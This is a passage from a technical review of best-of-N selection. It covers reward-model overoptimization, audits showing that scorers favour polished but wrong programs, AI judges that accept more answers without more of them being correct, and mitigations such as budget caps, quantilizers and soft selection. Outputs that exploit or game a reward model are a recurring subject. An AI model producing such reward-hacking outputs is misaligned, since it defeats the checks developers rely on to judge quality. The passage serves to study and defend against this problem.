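Only Eurus clearly shows the usual pattern of overoptimization, a rise followed by a fall. The 95% interval for its loss is 1.8 to 10.0 points. For Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, a single random program was better than the winner of any search. The results for Skywork-Llama and InternLM2-1.8B are in the same direction but did not pass the held-out test after correction for the number of tests.

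These reward models are weak overall, not just at the top. Four of the six order pairs of programs worse than a coin toss would, and the other two barely beat one. Large models can have this problem too, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters. Starling-7B is also one of the six. Its scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, but they tested it on chat text rather than code.

The outcome also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus, tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The sign also changed between language models for the other five reward models. A team that changes its language model therefore needs to repeat the audit, even if the reward model and task stay the same.

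The wrong programs at the top looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more likely to parse and to define the requested function, and more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, though they contained examples or assertions less often. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores, but the pattern fits a reward model that scores programs by their appearance without running them.

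The audit covers only reward models and outputs from 2024 or earlier. It also used only 32 outputs per prompt, so it would hardly have detected a fault in the top 0.1% of ranks.

### A failure that depended on the input format

Gui and colleagues also generated a larger pool of 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K. Four newer reward models scored every answer, first with the question and then without it, which gave eight curves for each condition, one per model and dataset. The only statistically supported decline was for the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH-500, when it scored answers without the question.

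The obvious explanation is that a reward model can't score an answer properly without the question. A test of this explanation kept the normal chat layout but replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" or with the question from a different problem.

| What Tulu-3 received | Pairs ordered correctly | Excess in the top 1% (points) | Best N | Correctness lost by N = 256 (points, 95% interval) |
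|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Question omitted | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The missing question does not explain Tulu-3's poor performance on answers alone, because the model did almost as well as usual when the question was omitted but the layout was kept. The answer-only condition also changed the layout by sending the answer as if it were the user's message, and this probably caused much of the poor performance. A second reward model, Skywork's Qwen3-4B, did well on answers alone, ordering them correctly 80% of the time. A software error that puts text in the wrong field could therefore cause overoptimization in a reward model that works well when used properly.

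### Newer evidence from AI judges

Many developers now have a general language model grade outputs instead of training a reward model. Results for these AI judges are mixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as judges and found that the average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 at N = 40, with no sign of a decline. The paper treated scores from a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the true quality, so any preference that model shares with the judges would count as a gain.

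The results look worse when the selected answers are checked. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge its own work. Between N = 1 and N = 16, the share of selected programs that the judge accepted rose from about 47% to 88%, while the share that passed the unit tests rose from 27% to 29%. The pass rate did not fall, but nearly all of the apparent improvement was false. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate at N = 16 was 38 percentage points above the pass rate. This gap shrank to 23 points when the judge had to commit to its own solution before comparing it with the candidate, which it could see throughout. The same instruction made the small judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong.

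In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), picking the answer with the highest judge score gave roughly no improvement over a majority vote among the answers, though those results have not yet been replicated with other random seeds. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents are less accurate when they pick one sound attempt from among four to seven flawed ones than when they compare a pair. Some of that drop is expected because each added flawed attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong, so the drop doesn't show that the highest scores are especially unreliable.

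Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 chat prompts with four responses each. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that would come from always picking the best response, as measured by a reference score. One cause was that GPT-5 often gave tied scores. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs of responses tied. In a test of choosing between two responses, having GPT-5 compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%, though some of the test pairs were very easy.

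The second cause matters for any audit. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all responses, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts get good responses from every model, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. This is why the audit by Gui and colleagues ranks outputs within each prompt.

### Which warning signs work?

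Gui and colleagues compared three ways to predict where a smaller budget would help. They tested each of the 65 combinations on both halves of its prompts, for a total of 130 tests. In nine of these, a cap chosen on one half clearly improved correctness on the other. They report each predictor's AUC, the probability that it rates a random failing case as riskier than a random sound one; guessing would give 0.5.

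| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Share of pairs ordered correctly | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Tail excess and ordinary ranking accuracy identified the failing reward models about equally well, and nine failures are too few to tell which is better. The failing models ranked programs poorly in general, so a general test was enough to catch them. The two measures can still disagree. In one of the simulations with noisier scores for bad outputs, the score ordered 83% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-N declined. Ranking accuracy also doesn't show how many outputs are safe to sample, whereas the averages by rank show where quality starts to fall.

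The spread of the scores can be computed without labels, but it did no better than guessing. No statistic of the scores alone can be reliable, because the same scores can occur with opposite labels. In the earlier example where bad outputs had the noisier scores, an output that scored 6 had a 5% chance of being good. If the labels are swapped so that the good outputs have the noisier scores, every score stays the same, and so does any statistic computed from them, but an output that scores 6 now has a 95% chance of being good.

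### How many labels does it take?

Even a careful audit cannot show how best-of-N will perform at budgets larger than the audit's pool. Gui and colleagues prove that for any calibration curve and any pool size K, there is another curve that looks practically the same at every budget up to K, but under which best-of-N eventually falls back to the quality of a random output as N grows. For instance, a fault in the top 0.01% of ranks would go unnoticed with 32 outputs per prompt, but most of the winners at N = 10,000 would come from those ranks.

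The method of fitting the curve can also hide a drop in quality at the highest scores. Many calibration methods don't allow estimated quality to fall as the score rises. If three successive groups of equal size had correctness rates of 60%, 70% and 50%, such a method would report 60% for all three. When the fitted curve can't fall, the largest budget always looks at least as good as any other. An audit should use plain averages by rank, or a fit that allows quality to fall.

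Free-form fits have the opposite weakness, since they can show a peak where there is none. For Tulu-3 with answers alone, where the decline was real, different amounts of smoothing all put the best budget at 3 or 4. With the question included, the data did not support a decline, and the estimates ranged from 6 to 45. When the effect is small, the result also depends on how many top outputs are averaged. Eurus's tail excess was −1.4 points with the top four outputs and +0.3 with the top eight.

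Labeling outputs takes most of the effort. If a fraction p of the outputs in the top slice are correct, then n independent labels estimate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p near one half, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect Starling's loss of 16.5 points but not Eurus's 5.9. A 6-point loss would need about 280 labels to be two standard errors from zero. Tail excess also requires the average over all outputs. If another 100 independent labels are used to estimate that average, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07.

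The labels should come from many prompts, because outputs for the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, ten labels from each of ten prompts give only about as much information as 27 independent labels. Scoring outputs takes much less work than labeling them, so a developer choosing between best-of-10 and best-of-100 could sample 100 outputs for each of several hundred prompts, score them all, and label only two per prompt, the highest-scoring of the first ten and the highest-scoring of all 100.

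## What is gained and lost by discarding the highest scores?

Discarding the highest-scoring outputs can rescue a selection that would otherwise be worse than random if many of those outputs are bad. If they are good, discarding them throws away some of the best outputs. Whether keeping or discarding them loses more quality depends on the budget and on how steeply quality rises near the top. The arithmetic is clear, but researchers have hardly tested it on real reward models.

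### Three rules

A developer who distrusts the highest scores has three simple options.

- A percentile cut removes every output above score quantile c and returns the best of the rest. With c = 0.99, it removes any output that belongs to the top 1% of what the model would write for that prompt.
- A fixed drop removes the k highest-scoring outputs in the batch, whatever their scores, and returns the next one.
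- A budget cap lowers N and returns the highest score as usual.

A budget cap differs from discarding top outputs because it excludes outputs regardless of their scores, and best-of-N still selects the highest-scoring output that remains.

The effect of a percentile cut follows from the same reasoning as the formula for V(N). Suppose one of the N outputs lies at quantile u, below c. The rule returns it if each of the other N − 1 outputs either scores lower, which has probability u, or lies above the cut, which has probability 1 − c. Any of the N outputs could be the one returned, so its quantile has density

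N · (1 − c + u)^(N−1), for u between 0 and c.

The missing probability, (1 − c)^N, is the chance that every output scores above the cut. When that happens, the developer has to sample again. With eight outputs and the top 10% of scores discarded, this occurs once in 100 million batches.

This is the best-of-N density, N·u^(N−1), shifted down by 1 − c, so a 10% cut returns an output ten percentile points lower than best-of-N would. As N grows, the best-of-N winner approaches the top of the ranking and its expected quality tends to Q(1), whereas with the cut the output approaches quantile c and its quality tends to Q(c).

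A well-placed cut can therefore beat every budget cap. V(N) is a weighted average of the calibration curve, so it cannot exceed the curve's highest point for any N. If c is at that point, the value under a percentile cut approaches this maximum as N grows. In the earlier example with Cauchy error, the best cap returns a good output 63% of the time, while discarding the top quarter of scores and sampling many outputs brings that rate close to the curve's peak of 72%.

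Discarding a fixed number of the highest scores, k, only delays the problem. As N grows, the returned output still approaches the top of the ranking, and its quality still tends to Q(1).

### One percent of outputs exploit the reward model

Suppose 1% of outputs exploit the reward model. They score higher than all the others but have a quality of only 0.2. Among the remaining 99%, quality rises linearly with rank from 0.3 to 0.8. The average quality of all outputs is 0.55.

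As Wahi points out, best-of-N can return only what the language model writes, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces one and on the number of draws. Here a batch contains no exploiting output with probability 0.99^N, and the winner then has an average quality of 0.3 + 0.5·N/(N + 1). Otherwise the winner's quality is 0.2. Together these give

V(N) = 0.2 + 0.99^N · (0.1 + 0.5·N/(N + 1)).

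| Rule | N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Discard the top 0.5% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Discard the top 1% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discard the top 10% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drop the single top output | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Best-of-N performs best with eight or nine outputs, is worse than a random choice by N = 64, and returns an exploiting output 92% of the time at N = 256. A budget cap can therefore reach 0.70, while the exact cut reaches 0.80 but needs many more samples.

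Dropping the highest-scoring output works well at N = 64, where a batch that contains any outputs exploiting the reward model usually contains just one. At N = 256, the average batch has 2.6 of them, and when the first is removed, the second is selected instead.

Shrinking all the scores with one increasing function would leave the exploiting output on top. Shrinkage can fix this failure only if it accounts for the collapse in quality in the top 1%. It would then estimate the quality of those outputs at 0.2, below all the others, and select the same output as the exact cut.

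### Cutting too much and cutting too little

Suppose the reward model has no such fault, and quality rises linearly from 0.3 to 0.8 across all ranks. Discarding the top 10% then lowers the returned output's rank by ten percentile points, which reduces quality by 0.05 at any budget. Discarding the top 1% reduces quality by 0.005.

Discarding too few outputs can lower quality far more than discarding too many. If exploits that escape the cut make up a fraction r of all outputs, best-of-N selects one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^N. At N = 256, discarding the top 0.9% instead of the top 1% leaves r = 0.1%, so best-of-N selects an exploit 23% of the time and average quality falls from 0.80 to 0.66. Discarding the top 1.1% instead lowers average quality by about 0.0005, which is less than 1/200 of that loss.

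This asymmetry comes from the large budget. As N grows, the loss from cutting too much stays the same, while the chance of selecting a leftover exploit keeps rising. With eight outputs, making no cut is only 0.04 worse than the exact cut, and a 10% cut gains nothing.

At N = 256, discarding the highest 10% of scores gains 0.51 if the fault exists and loses 0.05 if it doesn't. For a developer who is unsure whether it exists, discarding them raises the expected result if the probability of the fault is above about 9%.

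A needless cut lowers quality only slightly here because quality rises gently near the top. But in the earlier example with normal quality and equally variable normal error, the best outputs lie far out in the tail, and a cut removes them. Best-of-16 gives an average quality of 1.25. Dropping the top output lowers this to 0.91, and discarding the top 10% lowers it to 0.72. With that 10% cut, the average can't exceed 0.91 however many outputs are sampled, whereas best-of-1,000 without a cut reaches 2.29. Discarding the top can therefore defeat the purpose of sampling many outputs if the goal is to find a rare, exceptionally good one.

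### Where to put the cut

A percentile cut is defined over all the outputs the model might write for a prompt, and a batch is a small sample of them. The top 1% of a batch of 256 is about three outputs, but in the example, dropping three gives an average quality of 0.64 rather than 0.80, because the number of exploiting outputs varies and a quarter of batches contain four or more. Dropping eight raises the average to 0.79, but doing the same with a batch of 16 would give 0.54, slightly worse than a random output. A developer therefore has to reset k, the number dropped, whenever the batch size changes.

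To place a cutoff at a true percentile, the developer needs a reference sample of scores for the same prompt. With 1,000 reference outputs, the estimated 98th percentile has a standard error of about 0.4 percentile points. Aiming to discard 2% would then nearly always remove the whole faulty 1%, and would lower quality by about 0.005. The drawback is the extra sampling, because 1,000 outputs is about four times the size of the batch.

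The developer must also know where quality starts to fall. Gui and colleagues show that the budget at which best-of-N peaks gives a rough estimate of this point. Adding one output to a batch of N changes the winner only if the new output scores higher than all the others. The winner rises from below a given quantile u to above it if the first N outputs all lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability u^N·(1 − u). This probability is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so a peak at budget N suggests that the calibration curve turns down near that quantile. When the Tulu-3 reward model scored mathematics answers without the questions, best-of-N peaked at N = 3, which suggests a downturn near the 75th percentile. A cut there would discard a quarter of the answers.

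The guide is inaccurate when quality drops suddenly. In the example where 1% of outputs exploit the reward model, the peak at N = 9 suggests the 90th percentile, although the exploiting outputs start at the 99th. At large budgets, erring in this direction does little harm, since a cut at the 90th percentile loses only 0.05.

### How dropping one output differs from sampling one fewer

There is an exact relation between these two changes. Take a batch of N outputs and remove one at random. The result is an ordinary batch of N − 1. With probability (N − 1)/N the winner is still there, and with probability 1/N it has gone and the runner-up takes its place. If W(N) is the runner-up's average quality, then

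V(N − 1) = ((N − 1)/N) · V(N) + (1/N) · W(N),

and rearranging gives

W(N) − V(N) = N · (V(N − 1) − V(N)).

So dropping the top output raises average quality exactly when sampling one fewer output would, and it changes quality N times as much. In the example, going from 64 outputs to 63 raises average quality by 0.003, while dropping the top one of 64 raises it by 0.20. When quality is still rising with N, dropping the top output lowers it N times as much as sampling one fewer would.

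To set a budget cap, a developer only needs to find where V(N) stops rising. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) has no more turning points than the calibration curve. If that curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the developer can raise the budget until the estimated V(N) first declines and stop there, because V(N) won't rise again.

### What tests on real reward models show

Experiments that discard the top-scoring outputs and measure the quality of the replacements are hard to find. Khalaf and colleagues built a setup that could be used for one. They generated 60,000 summaries, scored them with a reward model, and replaced each score past a chosen percentile with one that fell as true quality rose. They used these summaries to compare best-of-N with two softer selection rules, but did not test discarding.

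Gui and colleagues ran the nearest direct test, comparing a budget cap with soft selection on the 65 combinations of reward model and task in their audit. Soft selection draws one of the 32 outputs at random, with higher-ranked outputs more likely to be drawn. For the cap, they chose a budget on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, as in the audit, but kept all 32 outputs unless the first half showed a negative tail excess. They also used the first half to choose how strongly soft selection should favour high ranks.

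| Gain over best-of-32, in percentage points (95% interval) | Budget cap | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Six failing combinations | 9.24 (5.19 to 13.83) | 9.16 (5.11 to 13.39) |
| All 65 combinations | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) |

On the six failing combinations, the two methods are practically tied, probably because they often did the same thing. In four of them, the best budget was 1, so the cap simply returned a random program. Soft selection can also do this, by treating all ranks equally. Those four combinations account for more than four-fifths of the cap's total gain across the six.

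Averaged over all 65 combinations, six gains of 9.24 points come to 0.85 points, so the cap gained and lost almost nothing on the other 59. The same calculation gives 0.85 for soft selection, but its measured gain was 0.68, which implies an average loss of about 0.2 points on the other 59. The difference between the methods is too small to be statistically clear. Another advantage of the cap is that a developer who sets N = 1 generates one program instead of 32.

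Discarding the top outputs probably would not have worked as well for Starling-7B. It ordered only 39% of pairs correctly, so the programs ranked just below the top were probably poor too, and one of them would have been selected instead.

Discarding the highest scores looks more promising for Eurus-7B. Its tail excess was −1.4 points for the top four programs but +0.3 for the top eight, so the programs ranked fifth to eighth must have been about 2.0 points above average. Returning one of these instead of one of the top four would therefore have gained about 3.4 points, though with only about 500 prompts, a difference of that size could be noise. Any audit that averages correctness by rank also tests fixed drops, because the average at the fifth rank is the correctness a developer would get by discarding the top four programs and returning the next one.

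### Stopping before the bad outputs arrive

Yano and colleagues propose a budget cap that adapts to each prompt and needs no labels. The cap is based on n*, their estimate of the point where the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one.

1. Sample and score at least 32 outputs.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
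3. If the lower component has the larger standard deviation, calculate n* from the fitted means and standard deviations.
4. Stop once the number of outputs has reached n*, and return the highest-scoring output so far. Otherwise, continue sampling and repeat the fit.

They tested the rule on 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four reward models with a planned budget of 8,192. The declining cases are those Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking.

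| Reward model | All cases, best-of-N | All cases, early stopping | Declining cases, best-of-N | Declining cases, early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

Early stopping mainly saves samples. It roughly doubled accuracy in the declining cases for three of the four reward models, but it recovered only part of the loss. With 32 samples, the smallest Skywork model had got 15.8% of those cases right, twice the share it got right with early stopping. Plain best-of-N could also have saved samples with a smaller fixed budget. If we interpolate between the budgets that Yano and colleagues report, early stopping beats best-of-N with the same average number of samples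 by 0.1 to 0.2 points for the Skywork models and by nearly a point for the Llama model.

Without labels, the rule has to rely on correct answers scoring higher on average, which was false in 11% of cases. This does harm only if the correct answers' scores also vary more, because accuracy would then have recovered at larger budgets. Both conditions held in 1.4% of cases, and stopping only when the two means differ by at least 1 reduces this to 0.4%. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers had the larger spread, a pattern that eventually makes best-of-N accuracy decline. Yet overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples for all four reward models, so in most of those cases the decline must either be small or begin only at much larger budgets.

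Early stopping also keeps any exploiting output already sampled. In the example where 1% of outputs exploit the reward model, a batch of 32 contains at least one such output 28% of the time, and best-of-32 has an average quality of 0.62, already well below its peak. Fitting two normal curves to 32 scores would rarely detect a fault that affects only 1% of outputs.

### Screening by a second signal

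A cut based on the score alone can't distinguish an excellent output from one that gets the same score by exploiting the reward model. A second signal can sometimes distinguish them. For problems with a short final answer, one such signal is the number of sampled solutions that reach the same answer.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, discard rare answers and then use the reward model to choose among the rest. They group the sampled solutions by final answer, remove every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α, and return the one with the highest average score. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem, the results were:

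| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No screen | 83.6% |
| Screen with α = 0.003 (at least 2 of 500 samples) | 86.0% |
| Screen with α = 0.015 (at least 8 of 500 samples) | 87.4% |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 86.4% |

Removing answers that appeared only once produced 2.4 of the 3.8 points gained. But a majority vote, which uses no reward model, did almost as well, so the reward scores added at most one point over counting answers alone. Di and colleagues also tested harder competition problems, varying N from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, but the screened version did not, and from N = 200 it beat both best-of-N and majority voting.

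Rarity is a useful warning because a large error in a rare answer's score has little effect on the reward model's average error. Suppose the model's mean squared error over ordinary outputs is ε². If an answer makes up at least a share α of those outputs and its score is off by Δ, it contributes at least αΔ² to that average, so Δ can't exceed ε/√α. If ε is 0.05 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the score of an answer with a 1% share can be off by at most 0.5, and with a 4% share, by at most 0.25. The score of an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples can be off by any amount on that scale.

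The screen fails when the correct answer is rare. Di and colleagues set α in their proof to three-quarters of the correct answer's share, which nobody knows in advance. If the language model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, even the mildest threshold in the table would usually remove the only correct solution.

Shrinkage could use the same counts without discarding any answers. A single score is noisier than an average of 50 scores, so the highest average is likely to belong to a rare answer. Suppose quality and the error in each score both have a variance of 1, the errors are independent, and the prior mean is 0. A rare answer with a single score of 2.5 shrinks to 1.25, while a common answer that averages 1.5 over 50 solutions shrinks only to 1.47 and now ranks higher. Unlike a threshold, shrinkage would still let a rare answer win if its score were high enough. Shrinkage would not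 help if the reward model made the same mistake on all 50 solutions.

*Majority of the Bests* (2025) also uses agreement between answers. It repeatedly draws batches from the sampled outputs, finds the best-of-N winner in each batch, and returns the final answer that wins most often. If the batches are small, most of them won't contain a rare exploit. For example, a single exploiting output in a pool of 256 appears in about 12% of batches of 32. The method beat best-of-N, majority voting and score-weighted voting in most of 30 experimental setups, and it has no threshold to tune. Like the frequency screen, it works only for tasks with a discrete final answer.

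For essays, summaries and other outputs that have no final answer to count, a developer could screen by novelty, removing outputs that look too unlike the model's usual ones and ranking the rest by score. *From Curiosity to Caution* comes closest to testing this, but it subtracts a penalty for novelty instead of removing outputs, so it can also reorder the ones a screen would keep. In one of its examples, a short, correct answer that ranked 976th out of 1,000 by score moved up to first place. Discarding a fixed number of the highest scores would have required dropping 975 outputs to reach that answer.

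## Can one keep the top scores but limit their influence?

A developer can pick among the candidates at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds, up to a limit. This method sometimes returns the highest-scoring output, whereas best-of-N always does and discarding never does. It prevents the worst failures that occur when N is large, but it rarely does much better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

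We can compare the rules by the largest weight each gives to any output. An output's weight is the probability that the rule returns it, divided by the probability that the language model writes it in a single attempt. A random choice gives every output a weight of 1. Best-of-N gives an output at score quantile u a weight of N·u^(N−1), which reaches N at the highest score. If a fraction f of outputs exploit the reward model, a rule whose weights never exceed M returns one of them with probability at most M·f. For best-of-N that limit is N·f, so it rises with every extra sample. Under the other rules, N can grow without raising the largest weight.

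### Picking at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the simplest such rule in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. It ranks the options that some ordinary process would produce, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. A quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much harm on average as the ordinary process, because no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) derives the same rule for language models, with M in place of 1/q.

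1. Choose a cap M, sample N outputs and score them.
2. Keep the N/M highest-scoring outputs, rounding up.
3. Return one of these at random.

With N = 256 and M = 10, the rule picks among the top 26 outputs. If N is no larger than M, step 2 keeps only one output, so the rule is the same as best-of-N. The cap holds exactly even for small batches. An output that the model writes with probability p appears Np times on average in N draws, and the rule returns each appearance with probability at most M/N, so it returns that output with probability at most Mp.

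Sriraman and Block derive this rule by maximizing the expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is the average amount by which weights exceed M, multiplied by the full range of the scores. Moving probability to an output already at weight M increases the penalty by the full range per unit of probability moved. The expected score can't rise by more than that, so the move never helps. The best distribution therefore gives weight M to the top-scoring 1/M of outputs and zero to the rest.

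In the earlier example where 1% of outputs exploit the reward model, picking from the top 10% returns one of those outputs about 10% of the time. Its average quality is 0.72 at both N = 64 and N = 256, compared with 0.51 and 0.25 for best-of-N. Discarding the top 10% gives 0.75. If the reward model doesn't have this fault, discarding still gives 0.75, but picking from the top 10% gives about 0.775. With these numbers, discarding has the higher expected quality only if the chance of the fault is above about 40%.

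The difference is larger when the best outputs lie far out in the tail. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, picking at random from the top 10% gives an average quality of 1.24, about the same as best-of-16. Discarding the top 10% gives at most 0.91. Best-of-1,000 gives 2.29, so the cap also loses a lot of quality if the scores are trustworthy.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on N

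Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the probability that the returned output is truly better than a random output from the same model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by the pairwise error ε, the probability that its scores rank two random outputs in the opposite order to their true quality, with a tie in score or true quality, but not both, counting half.

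If the scores were right, an output from the top 1/M would have a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M), which is its average quantile. The true win rate can differ from this only where score and quality disagree. Replacing one of two random outputs with the selected one makes any given disagreement at most M times as likely, so

true win rate ≥ 1 − 1/(2M) − M·ε,

less at most 1/N because the batch is finite. The harm from reward error grows with M, and N doesn't enter into it.

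If the reward model misorders one random pair in a thousand (ε = 0.001), the best cap is about 22, which guarantees a win rate of at least 0.955 however many outputs the developer samples. For best-of-N, the same argument guarantees a win rate of at least N/(N + 1) − N·ε. This bound peaks at 0.938 when N = 31 and guarantees nothing at N = 1,000.

These worst-case guarantees are weak for real reward models. The best guarantee is 1 − √(2ε), which beats a random choice only if the reward model misorders fewer than 12.5% of pairs. The models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries disagreed with about 31% of human comparisons, although some of that is disagreement among the people. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the example with 1% exploits, ε is about 2%, so M = 10 guarantees a win rate of 0.75, but the actual win rate is 0.86.

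### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N samples N outputs and can return any of them. It gives output i, with score sᵢ, the weight e^(βsᵢ) and returns one output with probability proportional to its weight. At β = 0 every output is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-N.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive the exponential weights from a simple aim, which is to maximise the expected score plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. Entropy measures how evenly the rule spreads its probability, so a small β favours spreading it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an output's weight is highest when it scores 1 and the other N − 1 candidates score 0. It is then

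N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−β)),

and the logarithm of this number is their upper bound on the KL divergence from the model's ordinary outputs. As N grows, the bound settles at β, whereas the divergence of best-of-N keeps rising. The bound is loose when scores are evenly spread. With β = 10 and many samples it is 10, and the actual divergence is about 1.3.

Unlike best-of-N, this rule depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so one unusually high score can undo the softening. With β = 1 and scores of 1, 2, 3 and 9, it picks the last output 99.6% of the time, almost as often as best-of-N would. Aminian and colleagues avoid this by assuming that scores have been converted to quantiles, so no score can be far above the rest. They find that smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

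### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use weights that rise linearly with the score above a cutoff. Once the developer sets a penalty η, the rule works in three steps.

1. Sample N outputs, score them, and find the cutoff t at which the average of max(0, (s − t)/η) over the batch equals 1.
2. Give an output with score s the weight max(0, (s − t)/η). Anything below the cutoff gets zero.
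3. Go through a second batch of N outputs and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or one extra random output if none is. (In the experiments, the team reused the first batch.)

A larger η lowers the cutoff and spreads the choice over more outputs. As η approaches zero, only the top output keeps any weight.

The table gives the percentage chance that each rule returns each of five outputs, with β = 5, η = 0.2 and M = 2.5.

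| Score | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | Pessimism | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 23 | 33 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 64 | 53 | 50 |

The straight-line weights come from maximising the expected score minus η times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (w − 1)² for weights w. This penalty suits a reward model with a known mean squared error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average scoring error among selected outputs can't exceed

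√(average of w² × mean squared error),

so keeping the squared weights small limits how much error the selection can let in. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because the rule allows for the errors being as harmful as the bound permits.

To see how much the shape of the weights matters, one can set all four rules in the example with 1% exploits so that each rule's largest weight is 10. Best-of-N then takes 10 samples, and the other three rules take many. Scores here are quantiles.

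| Rule | Quality with the fault | Quality without it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.702 | 0.755 |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 10 | 0.697 | 0.750 |
| Pessimism, η = 0.02 | 0.713 | 0.767 |
| Quantilizer, M = 10 | 0.720 | 0.775 |

The differences are small, and best-of-10 takes by far the least compute. Most of the protection comes from limiting the largest weight, which a low budget also does. This fits the held-out comparison by Gui and colleagues, in which soft selection and a budget cap performed about equally well on the failing reward models.

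### Is tuned best-of-N optimal?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is suboptimal even with the ideal N, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Both results can hold because optimality is measured differently in each.

Huang and colleagues measure expected true quality, and they measure the reward model by its root-mean-square error ρ over ordinary outputs. Their bounds compare each rule with an ideal selector, and they depend on how rarely the language model writes what that selector would return. Let C be the average weight of the outputs that the ideal selector returns. If it always picks from the best 1% of outputs, C is 100. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of quality, the shortfall from the ideal selector is

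- at least √C · ρ for any rule, in the worst case,
- at most about √C · ρ for pessimism with the best η,
- about (C·ρ²)^(1/3) for best-of-N with the best N.

Making the reward model's error a hundred times smaller cuts the worst-case shortfall a hundredfold under pessimism, but only about 22-fold under best-of-N. One reason is that best-of-N picks the top-scoring output however small its lead, and a tiny lead could easily be an error. A larger N is more likely to include a rare excellent output, but it also gives rare mistakes more weight. Pessimism controls these two effects with separate settings.

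With win rate, the size of a lead no longer matters. An output that beats 99% of the others is almost as good as one that beats 99.99%, however much better the second one really is. The proofs against best-of-N rely on rare outputs with high value, and these hardly affect a win rate. Sriraman and Block show that every rule has a worst case in which it falls short by about the smallest possible value of

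M·ε + (the ideal selector's excess weight above M),

and that best-of-N with a tuned N comes within a logarithmic factor of it. By this measure pessimism can be the worse choice. For any factor, however large, there are cases where its shortfall at the best η exceeds the quantilizer's at the best M by that factor.

The error measures differ just as much. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the pairwise error. If many outputs have almost the same quality, tiny errors can scramble their order, which gives a large pairwise error but a negligible squared error. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error guarantees nothing about expected quality when quality has no upper limit. In their construction, a mistake confined to a fraction ε of outputs adds at most about ε to the pairwise error, but those outputs can have arbitrarily high quality.

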